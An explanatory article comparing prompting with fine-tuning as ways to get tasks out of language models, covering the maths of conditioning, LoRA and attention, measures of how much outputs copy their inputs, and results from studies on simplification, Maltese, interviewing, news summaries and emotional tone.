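# Prompting versus fine-tuning as ways of getting a task out of a language model, and why prompted models copy their inputs

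## What prompting and fine-tuning do to a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text, and the two main ways to get it to do a particular task are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means describing the task in the text the model reads, while fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task. The same model often scores differently under the two methods, and it is not obvious which score better reflects what the model can do.

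Text simplification, which means rewriting a sentence in easier words while keeping its meaning, shows the difference well. Take the sentence "The economic downturn had a profound effect on small businesses across the region." It comes from a prompt that Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify-This*, wrote for a comparison of the two methods. A model could handle it in at least four ways:

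- In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the sentence, and nothing else. The instruction might be "Simplify the sentence. Use common words; keep the meaning." The model might reply, "The bad economy had a big effect on small businesses in the region."
- In few-shot prompting, the instruction comes with a handful of worked examples, called demonstrations. One of Cohen and colleagues' demonstrations turns "The committee reached a unanimous decision after extensive deliberations" into "The group agreed after talking for a long time." After a few of these, the model might write, "The bad economy hurt many small businesses in the area."
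- A model fine-tuned for simplification needs no explanation. Cohen and colleagues gave theirs the single word "Simplify:" and the sentence, because training on about 124,000 sentence pairs had already fixed what should follow. The reply might be, "The economic downturn hurt small businesses in the region."
- The model might return the sentence exactly as it came. Any of the set-ups above can end this way, though Cohen and colleagues report it as a tendency of prompted models in particular.

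### Conditioning and training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is therefore a product with one factor for each output token:

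P(y | x; Φ) = P(y₁ | x; Φ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁; Φ) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; Φ) × …

Φ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. The model conditions on everything between the bar and the semicolon.

Prompting changes what the model is conditioned on and leaves its weights Φ at their existing values, Φ₀. The user puts context c in front of the input x, and the model computes P(y | c, x; Φ₀), where y is the output. In the zero-shot setting c is an instruction, and in the few-shot setting it also contains k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ). These terms follow *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which named the settings by the number of demonstrations and allowed no weight updates in any of them.

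Fine-tuning changes Φ. The developer collects input-output pairs from the task and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each target output a higher probability. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write this as maximising the summed log probability of the target tokens. That is the same as minimising a loss:

loss(Φ) = − Σ over pairs (x, y) Σ over tokens t of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; Φ)

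Suppose the target simplification begins "The bad economy hurt", and the model assigns "hurt" a probability of 0.1 given the source and the first three words. That token adds about 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. The training procedure calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss on a batch of pairs, applies the changes, and repeats the process with the next batch.

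Before fine-tuning, a model may give most of the probability after "The" to "economic", because that is the next word in the source. Each training pair whose target continues differently from its source moves probability away from the copied word. A training set full of near-copies would do the opposite, so fine-tuning protects against copying only if the pairs contain real rewriting.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task ends up with its own complete version of the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains far fewer numbers. In the best-known variety, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), Hu and colleagues freeze an original weight matrix W₀ and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 4, B and A together hold about 98,000.

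The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably has little effect on the score in most studies. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset outgrew the capacity of the added matrices. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and it did worse when applied only to the model's attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. A LoRA run with poorly chosen settings can therefore make fine-tuning look weaker than it is. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when their scores are equal.

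### Base, instruction-tuned and task-tuned models

The choice of starting model matters as much as the method. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books, papers and code, so it continues whatever text it is given. After a line such as "Simplify the following sentence", it may write a simplification or another worksheet exercise, since real documents contain both.

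Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this undermines many tests of base models. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that produces a wrong answer may be correctly continuing a page like that, so its output may not be an attempt at the task. Their argument is about reasoning tests, but it also applies to simplification. A base model that repeats its input may have failed to simplify, or the prompt may not have made a simplification the likely next text.

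An instruction-tuned model has had further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters, or weights, on a mixture of 62 existing datasets, writing ten instruction templates for each. They then tested it only on kinds of task they had left out of the mixture. Without demonstrations, the tuned model beat GPT-3, a larger base model, on 20 of 25 datasets. Much of the gain came from the instructions, since models tuned on inputs and outputs without them did substantially worse on the unseen tasks.

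Two of their results limit the claim. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction is redundant, and it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Small models have since gained a great deal from it, at least in mathematics. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 67.2% on a set of competition problems, while the base version scored 29.0%. That model's tuning data may well have included mathematics, though, so this is a weaker test than the one Wei and colleagues ran on unseen tasks.

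Current models go through more stages than Wei and colleagues' did. Chan and colleagues describe the usual sequence, which starts with instruction tuning. Special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response counts towards the loss. In preference tuning, which comes next, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete recent example from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion tokens of more selective data. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to make the versions that users talk to.

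That intermediate stage, which developers call midtraining, blurs the line between base and instruction-tuned models. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text in instruction format, and Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in theirs to prepare for the later stages. Instructions can also get in through the outputs of other language models, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out may be in the training data of recent base models. A "base" model from 2025 may therefore have trained on many instructions and replies, which is much less likely for one from 2020.

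This may be partly why large base models now do so well with the right prompt. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 95.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and the instruction-tuned version solved 91.5%, according to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* The scoring was generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of twenty attempts was right. The demonstrations also showed the base model what kind of text should come next, which removed much of the ambiguity that worries Chan and colleagues.

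Finally, a task-tuned model is a base or instruction-tuned model that has been trained further on input-output pairs from a single task.

It follows that a chat model has already gone through fine-tuning before anyone prompts it, quite possibly on the very task in the prompt. "Prompted versus fine-tuned" can therefore refer to several different comparisons:

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | What differs apart from the method |
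|---|---|---|
| Base model | The same base model, tuned on the task | Nothing in the starting weights, but the prompted model may not treat the prompt as a request |
| Instruction-tuned model | The same model, tuned further on the task | Nothing in the starting weights |
| Instruction-tuned model | Its base version, tuned on the task | The prompted model has had extra training on many tasks |
| Large chat model | Small model, tuned on the task | Size, pretraining data and all later training |

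A comparison isolates the effect of prompting versus fine-tuning only if both start from the same weights. Comparing a large chat model with a small tuned one can show which to use, but any of the differences in the last row could explain the result. A single study can also mix these cases. Cohen and colleagues' nine models include BART, which was pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. Flan-T5, unlike BART, has been trained to follow requests such as "Simplify:".

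### Measuring how much a model copies

The simplest measure is the identical ratio, the share of outputs that exactly match their inputs. Cohen and colleagues first remove stray spaces and standardise the character encoding, so that trivial differences do not hide a copy. The measure is easy to interpret but strict, since an output that differs by a single word is not counted. A low ratio does not guarantee quality. Cohen and colleagues warn that a ratio of zero sometimes means the model is repeating parts of the prompt or writing something unrelated.

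Research on summarization supplies finer measures. It has long distinguished extractive summaries, which consist largely of passages lifted from the source, from abstractive ones, which are largely reworded. One way to place a summary between the two is to count its novel n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive words. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, are the usual reference for this measure, and *A more abstractive summarization model* (2020) gives it as a formula:

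novelty = (unique n-grams in the output that do not occur in the source) ÷ (all unique n-grams in the output)

*Not too long do read* (2025) applied the measure to very short summaries of scientific papers and found that human writers used more new wording than any of the language models tested.

Coverage and density come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, who needed to describe the summaries of 1.3 million news articles. Their procedure goes through the output from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also appears in the source. If there is one, the procedure marks it as a copied fragment and jumps to the word after it. If there is none, the word counts as new. With |f| for the length of a fragment and |S| for the length of the output, both in words:

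coverage = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in copied fragments. Density uses the square of each fragment's length, so long fragments count for more. If a 10-word summary has one copied fragment of 6 words and another of 2, its coverage is (6 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4) ÷ 10 = 4.0. If the eight copied words had come from eight separate places in the source, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would drop to 0.8. Together, the two measures can be used to distinguish a summary that copies whole phrases from one that only shares its source's vocabulary.

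Here are the measures for three possible outputs for the sentence about the economic downturn, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Output | Identical to input | Novel 2-grams | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence unchanged | Yes | 0% | 1.00 | 13.0 |
| The sentence with "big" in place of "profound" | No | 17% | 0.92 | 5.7 |
| "The bad economy hurt many small businesses in the area." | No | 89% | 0.40 | 0.6 |

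The middle row is the awkward case because a model that swaps one word per sentence would have an identical ratio of zero while doing almost no simplifying, and this would be visible only in the other columns. Density also grows with sentence length, so averages from datasets with different sentence lengths are hard to compare. For example, an exact copy scores 13 for a 13-word sentence and 30 for a 30-word sentence.

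None of these measures distinguishes good rewriting from bad. In an early system's summary, printed by See and colleagues, Nigeria's new government is confident that it can "destabilize nigeria's economy", where the article had said that it could thwart criminals. An invention like this can raise the novelty score just as a good paraphrase does. Some copying is also correct, because a simplification should usually keep names, numbers and words that are already simple.

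### What is in dispute

Prompting and fine-tuning are both forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a procedure obtains and the best score any procedure could get from the same model. Nobody observes that best score directly, which is one reason it is hard to settle which method shows more of what a model can do. A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the prompt missed an ability the model already had, or that the training added the ability, in which case the score is weaker evidence of what the original model could do.

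The models that copy might do so because of prompting itself, which leaves the source text in the model's input and the weights unchanged. They could also copy because they were never trained to follow instructions, or because the prompts were poor. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about newer and larger models.

If one model performs better when both are prompted and the other performs better when both are fine-tuned, calling either one "more capable" has no clear meaning unless the writer says which method the comparison used and why that method was right for its purpose.

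## The case for fine-tuning

A prompt has to both specify the task and get the model to start doing it. The case for fine-tuning is that training on examples does both more reliably, so the model's score comes closer to the best it can reach.

It is hard to specify a task fully in words. "Simplify the sentence" leaves open how much to cut, whether to split long sentences, and whether to replace a technical term or explain it. A prompt writer can add rules for these points, but most datasets also have conventions that nobody has written down, and a handful of demonstrations will show only some of them. A model fine-tuned on thousands of input-output pairs learns these unwritten conventions, including the usual length, format and wording of the outputs.

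Getting the model to start the task is a separate problem. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) asked EuroLLM Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model whose instruction tuning had included Maltese, to translate English into Maltese. They scored it with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. With an instruction alone, the model scored 0.0. Even a poor Maltese translation would share some letters with the reference, so the model was presumably not producing one. With a single demonstration in the prompt, it scored 60.4. The first score alone would have wrongly suggested that the model knew no Maltese.

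### What a prompt cannot change

A user can improve a bad prompt, as that example shows, but some theoretical work argues that no prompt can produce certain changes. The best-known argument, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023), concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens.

At each position i, an attention head scores every token j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight is

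Aᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · Hxⱼ) ÷ Σᵣ exp(xᵢ · Hxᵣ)

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents the token at position i, and H is a matrix built from the model's weights. The head's output at position i is a weighted average, tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wxⱼ, where W is another weight matrix.

Now put one extra token, with vector s, in front of the input:

1. The score for each input token stays the same, because it depends only on H and the two tokens' own vectors.
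2. The sum under the division sign gains one term, exp(xᵢ · Hs). The new token therefore takes some share α of the attention, and every other weight shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − α)Aᵢⱼ.
3. The output becomes αWs + (1 − α)tᵢ, which is the old output pulled towards a fixed vector, Ws.

Suppose an attention head gives three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If an added prompt token takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. No prompt can reverse that order within the layer, but fine-tuning can because it changes H.

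Petrov and colleagues worked this out for prefix-tuning, which trains vectors and places them in front of the input at every layer. A trained prefix can do anything a text prompt can, so any limit on prefixes also applies to prompts.

The researchers then tested the argument on very small transformers. They trained a model with one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. A second model learned four tasks in pretraining, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, and picked the right one about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix raised its accuracy to at least 90% on whichever task they chose. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1%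 on counting how often each digit occurred, which required a new skill. LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model, using the same number of trained parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

On this account, a prompt can only select and combine skills the model learned in pretraining, and adding a new skill requires changing the weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in a different way in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and the prompt as evidence about what kind of data it is predicting. For some target tasks, no prompt provides enough evidence, and the weights have to be tuned.

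However, the attention argument is exact only within a single layer. A prompt changes the first layer's output, so it can change the attention weights in the second. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is more restricted than what fine-tuning can do, but they did not measure how much the restriction matters in a large model. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but the prefix-tuned models still performed badly.

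Other theorems seem to point the opposite way. Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a related result for an attention layer with random, untrained weights. According to *Ask, and it shall be given*, there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. These theorems prove that a suitable prefix or transformer exists, but not that training would find the prefix or that a model pretrained on ordinary text would be the right transformer. The first two also rely on vectors of arbitrary numbers, which users can't type into a chat window.

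A counting argument shows that one-token text prompts cannot specify every task. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V such prompts, but there are Vⱽ tasks that assign an output token to each possible input token. With three tokens, that is 3 prompts and 27 tasks. Longer prompts help, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be steered to every possible set of answers by prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. They also proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works for every case unless P = NP. This seems to us a weaker argument for fine-tuning, because finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general.

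Petrov and colleagues predicted that in-context learning would fail at translation into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Kalamang, a newly documented language. Putting a grammar book of about 100,000 tokens in the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 11.0 to 34.4 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes account of word order. The book's translated examples helped more than its explanations. The score was 30.8 with only the examples and 22.6 with only the explanations.

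The prediction was therefore too strong, at least for a model of Gemini's size. The same result is a reason not to apply too literally another theorem by Yu and colleagues, that a prompt much longer than its task will probably lead the model to give the same answer to every query with the same length and final token. But a translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs, scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

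### Early results with few examples

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) showed in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* that a few dozen examples can be enough for fine-tuning, despite its reputation for needing a lot of data. Their recipe, T-Few, starts from T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. It freezes T0 and trains vectors, containing about a million numbers, that scale some of the model's internal activations. It also adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes giving probability to wrong answers, and the other compares the possible answers after correcting for their length.

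Liu and colleagues fixed every setting in advance and trained on 20 to 70 examples per task, the same number that GPT-3 had received in its prompts. Across nine datasets that T0 had not been trained on, T-Few had a median accuracy of 72.4%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached 66.6%. On RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for the human baseline.

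T0 scored 66.9% on the nine datasets with no examples, so it was level with GPT-3 before any task-specific training. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for nearly all of T-Few's lead over GPT-3. T0 is one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, and its instruction tuning probably explains much of how it could start out level.

The cost figures need similar care. T-Few used about 1.1 trillion arithmetic operations per prediction and GPT-3 about 1,400 trillion, a ratio of nearly 1,300. That ratio is the product of three things:

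- GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters.
- T0's design halves the cost per token.
- GPT-3 had to process a median of 41 demonstrations with each question, which made its input 40 times longer.

Only the factor of 40 comes from prompting itself, and a user who reuses the same demonstrations can avoid nearly all of it by storing the model's intermediate results for them. Training T-Few on a task took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions. It ran for half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2.

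These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 was a base model from 2020, and every task was classification or multiple choice, where the model only has to rank a fixed list of answers.

The other argument for fine-tuning is reliability, and the early evidence for it comes from Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*. They used two small models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank in a text. A prompt for classifying film reviews might normally be the review followed by "It was ___". Logan and colleagues also tried a null prompt, which is just the review and the blank, and fine-tuned the models to fill in the right label word. They trained on 16 examples of each class and used another 16 to decide when to stop.

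Fine-tuning just 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights with null prompts, which contain no instructions, gave better results than in-context learning on all eight datasets. On yes-or-no reading questions, its score rose from 49.2% to 67.2%. ALBERT improved on seven of the eight datasets, but its score on those same reading questions fell from 68.0% to 52.8%. Wording still mattered, since prompts from earlier work gave the best average results after fine-tuning. In-context learning is weak in models of this size (under 350 million parameters), so the gap is poor evidence of how the two methods compare in large ones.

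### Maltese and interviewing

More recent evidence covers text generation as well as classification. Micallef and Borg prompted 55 open models with up to 15 billion parameters on 11 Maltese tasks, with either no demonstrations or one. For the nine tasks that had training data, they also fine-tuned much smaller models, including BERTu (126 million parameters, pretrained on Maltese) and mT5-Small (300 million, multilingual). The table gives the best score in each group, using the better of the two prompt settings.

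| Task (metric) | Training examples | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (F1) | 595 | 86.5 | 100.0 |
| News topics, SIB-200 (F1) | 701 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| Topics of Bible verses (F1) | 860 | 34.2 | 77.5 |
| News categories (F1) | 10,784 | 36.1 | 58.3 |
| Topics of EU laws (F1) | 17,521 | 18.5 | 67.1 |
| Translation from English (chrF) | 1,000,000 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
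| Describing data in words (chrF) | 13,211 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
| Summaries of EU laws (Rouge-L) | 940 | 7.7 | 42.5 |
| News headlines (Rouge-L) | 17,782 | 28.0 | 28.1 |

(F1 combines precision and recall, and Rouge-L measures the overlap in word order between an output and its reference.)

Fine-tuning won clearly on seven tasks, tied on headlines and lost on describing data. We discount the two rows on EU law, where Micallef and Borg had to truncate long documents to fit the prompted models' length limits. The result for Bible verses is more impressive, because fine-tuning on 860 examples gave more than double the best prompted score. BERTu's Maltese pretraining explains part of that gap, but mBERT, a multilingual model fine-tuned on the same verses, still reached 47.7.

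Prior exposure to Maltese also affected the prompted models' performance more than any other factor. This fits the view that prompting relies on what a model has already learned in pretraining and instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning has a less consistent advantage over a larger model. Micallef and Borg ran GPT-4o on 100 test items from each of four tasks. It trailed the fine-tuned mT5-Small on translation (69.7 against 75.9), was about equal on headlines, and scored nearly twice as high on describing data in words (61.9 against 31.6). "Small tuned models beat large prompted ones" is a fair summary for open models of up to 15 billion parameters in Maltese, but we would not extend it to the strongest models of 2026.

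English-language interviewing provides a different kind of test because the prompted and fine-tuned models started from the same weights. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 real dialogues in which one side draws information out of the other, such as oral histories, court proceedings and journalistic interviews. They gave each model five turns of a dialogue and had it write the interviewer's next turn. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, either with a detailed prompt or after LoRA fine-tuning on about 83,000 segments.

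The prompted model wrote too much. In the academic interviews, its turns averaged 39.5 tokens, while real interviewers' turns averaged 16.9. The fine-tuned model's turns were too short, at 11.2 tokens, but much closer to the real length. De Lima and Yang also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the human interviewer's actual words. A perplexity of 47 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning cut perplexity from 46.9 to 10.9 in academic interviews and from 22.6 to 10.9 in court proceedings.

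Fine-tuning is almost certain to lower perplexity, since training minimises it, so the gap in length is better evidence that examples convey style more reliably than instructions do. De Lima and Yang argue that a longer prompt could not reliably fix the length, but they used one prompt for all their models, so their experiment does not settle whether it could.

In their human evaluation, crowd workers rated 100 dialogue excerpts on five qualities, including how well the question probed and how far it moved the conversation on. On all five, they preferred the prompted model's questions to those of both the fine-tuned model and the real interviewers. De Lima and Yang suggest that the workers rewarded fuller, more polished turns. The fine-tuned model resembled human interviewers more closely, but nobody has shown that it was better at interviewing.

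### Objections

The most practical objection to fine-tuning is that labelled data can be unavailable or slow to produce. Two of the 11 Maltese tasks had no training set, so Micallef and Borg could not fine-tune a model for them. De Lima and Yang spent several weeks correcting and annotating transcripts by hand. Computation is a smaller concern. By Micallef and Borg's estimates, training mT5-Small on a task takes as much computation as roughly 1,200 predictions from Aya-101, the best prompted model overall, and each prediction after that takes about 1/800 as much as one from Aya-101. The classification results suggest that a few dozen to a few hundred examples can be enough when the answer is a label. For open-ended writing, the evidence here mostly involves thousands of examples or more, with Kalamang translation and the summaries of EU laws at the low end.

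A second worry is that a fine-tuned model learns the quirks of its dataset. De Lima and Yang found that very short turns such as "Okay" and "Hmm" generally harmed training, and they had to remove segments that ended in them. Fine-tuning clearly did worse than prompting on only one Maltese task, possibly because the training data for that task was noisy and produced by machine translation. On sentiment, mT5-Small got a perfect score of 100.0. Micallef and Borg are not sure how, but they suspect that the task is simple and that a mixture of languages in the texts gives useful clues. If so, the score measures how well the model exploits that dataset more than how well it identifies opinions in Maltese.

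The sorting model poses a more serious problem, because training gave it a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. Training on 50 examples is less likely to add an ability than training on a million, but no study described here measures whether it does.

Finally, fine-tuning can destroy other abilities. When Petrov and colleagues taught their model to sort in descending order, its accuracy on ascending order fell from 91% to 0%. This matters a lot for a model that has to do many jobs, but much less for one that will only simplify sentences or be tested on a single task. Parameter-efficient methods make the loss reversible, because the developer can remove the added numbers. T-Few's additions for 10,000 tasks would together take up about as much disk space as T0 itself.

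## The case for prompting

Prompting avoids some of these problems. A prompted model can't forget its other skills or absorb the quirks of a large training set, and any ability it shows must come from the model or the prompt. A capable model often needs only a prompt, and testing it without special training is sometimes fairer.

### GPT-3 and the need for task data

Brown and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2020, when fine-tuning was the standard method. Fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, which are hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental patterns that give away the answers, and then do worse on examples from elsewhere. Its benchmark score may therefore exaggerate how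 well it does the underlying task, even if the score matches a human's.

People usually need only a short instruction or a few examples to do a task. Brown and colleagues therefore thought that one-shot prompting, and sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with human performance. They conceded that a task can be unfairly hard with only an instruction. For example, someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't know what the table should include.

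The table sets some of GPT-3's few-shot scores beside the best fine-tuned scores that Brown and colleagues listed.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| COPA (everyday cause and effect) | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
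| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| QuAC (student-teacher dialogues) | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high-school reading exams) | 46.8 | 90.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered without searching any documents and beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million of them. The best fine-tuned model without a search step scored 60.5. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried other phrasings, but none worked well.

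Demonstrations were sometimes a good way to specify a task. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but the passage itself doesn't indicate that only one word is missing. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations and 86.4% with several in a fill-in-the-blank format that made this clear, although a single demonstration lowered the score to 72.5%. The benefit of demonstrations also tended to grow with model size. Newer models have room for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and researchers call using that many "many-shot prompting".

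These scores don't isolate the effect of the method. Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3, so every row compares a very large prompted model with a different, fine-tuned one. GPT-3 may also have had an unfair advantage, because a bug in the data filter left some test questions in its pretraining data, though Brown and colleagues found little effect on most datasets.

### News summaries that people preferred

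Three years later, prompting looked much stronger on at least one kind of open-ended writing. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate ten large language models' summaries of news articles, using 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. The reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles in CNN/DM, and the bold opening sentence of BBC articles in XSum.

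Zhang and colleagues ran all ten models with five demonstrations. They also ran six of them, three sizes of GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned counterparts, with no demonstrations. This zero-shot prompt was the article followed by an instruction to summarize it in three sentences, or in one for XSum. They added Pegasus and BRIO, two models that other researchers had fine-tuned for summarization. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

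| Model | CNN/DM: faithful | Coherent | Relevant | XSum: faithful | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B), zero-shot | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruct Ada (350M), zero-shot | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Davinci (175B), zero-shot | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3 (175B), five-shot | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
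| Instruct Davinci (175B), five-shot | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| The datasets' own references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. Without demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter Instruct Ada matched or beat the base GPT-3 on every rating, though GPT-3 is 500 times larger. The base model often ignored the instruction. After one summary it went on to write, "What is the main idea of the article?" (The sizes of the instruction-tuned models are Zhang and colleagues' inference from OpenAI's product names.)

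Zero-shot Instruct Davinci beat both fine-tuned models on five of the six ratings, losing only on XSum coherence. Goyal, Li and Durrett had also found in 2022 that people preferred prompted summaries.

Zhang and colleagues still consider the comparison with fine-tuning unsettled because of the last row of the table, which shows that raters judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful. The standard version of XSum removes the article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, so the reference can contain facts missing from the remaining text. Pegasus and BRIO were trained on summaries like these. Putting five of them in the prompt cut Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on XSum from 0.97 to 0.77, even as its coherence rose. A model trained on better summaries might have done much better, so the result shows only that a good instruction can beat fine-tuning on bad data.

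Poor references also distort automatic scores. On CNN/DM, the fine-tuned models scored higher than the prompted ones on Rouge-L, but human raters scored the prompted ones higher. Two of the Maltese results that favoured fine-tuning or showed a tie used Rouge-L, and they may understate the prompted models' performance for the same reason.

To get better references, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset. Raters compared these summaries with Instruct Davinci's and preferred each about equally often, though they rarely agreed with one another. Instruct Davinci copied far more, with a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 12.1, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for the writers. The researchers analysed ten pairs by hand and found that only the model sometimes copied whole sentences. Heavy copying evidently did not put readers off. One freelancer, whose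 own summaries were mostly reworded, preferred the model's 57% of the time. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the freelancers' summaries, which would have been a fairer test of fine-tuning.

### Emotional tone

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) applied prompting and fine-tuning to the same model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The model had to answer questions while expressing a given emotion, for example by naming the capital of France with disgust. Each prompt was tested on 80 questions with six emotions, for a total of 480 answers. A separate classifier labelled the emotion in each answer, and these labels were used to calculate an F1 score between 0 and 1.

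The best few-shot prompt, with six human-written demonstrations, scored 0.785. A version of the model that Sahler and Jentzsch fine-tuned on 96 examples scored 0.743, almost the same as the best zero-shot prompt (0.739). The fine-tuned model also repeated itself, and it answered 90.4% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 97.5% for the few-shot prompt.

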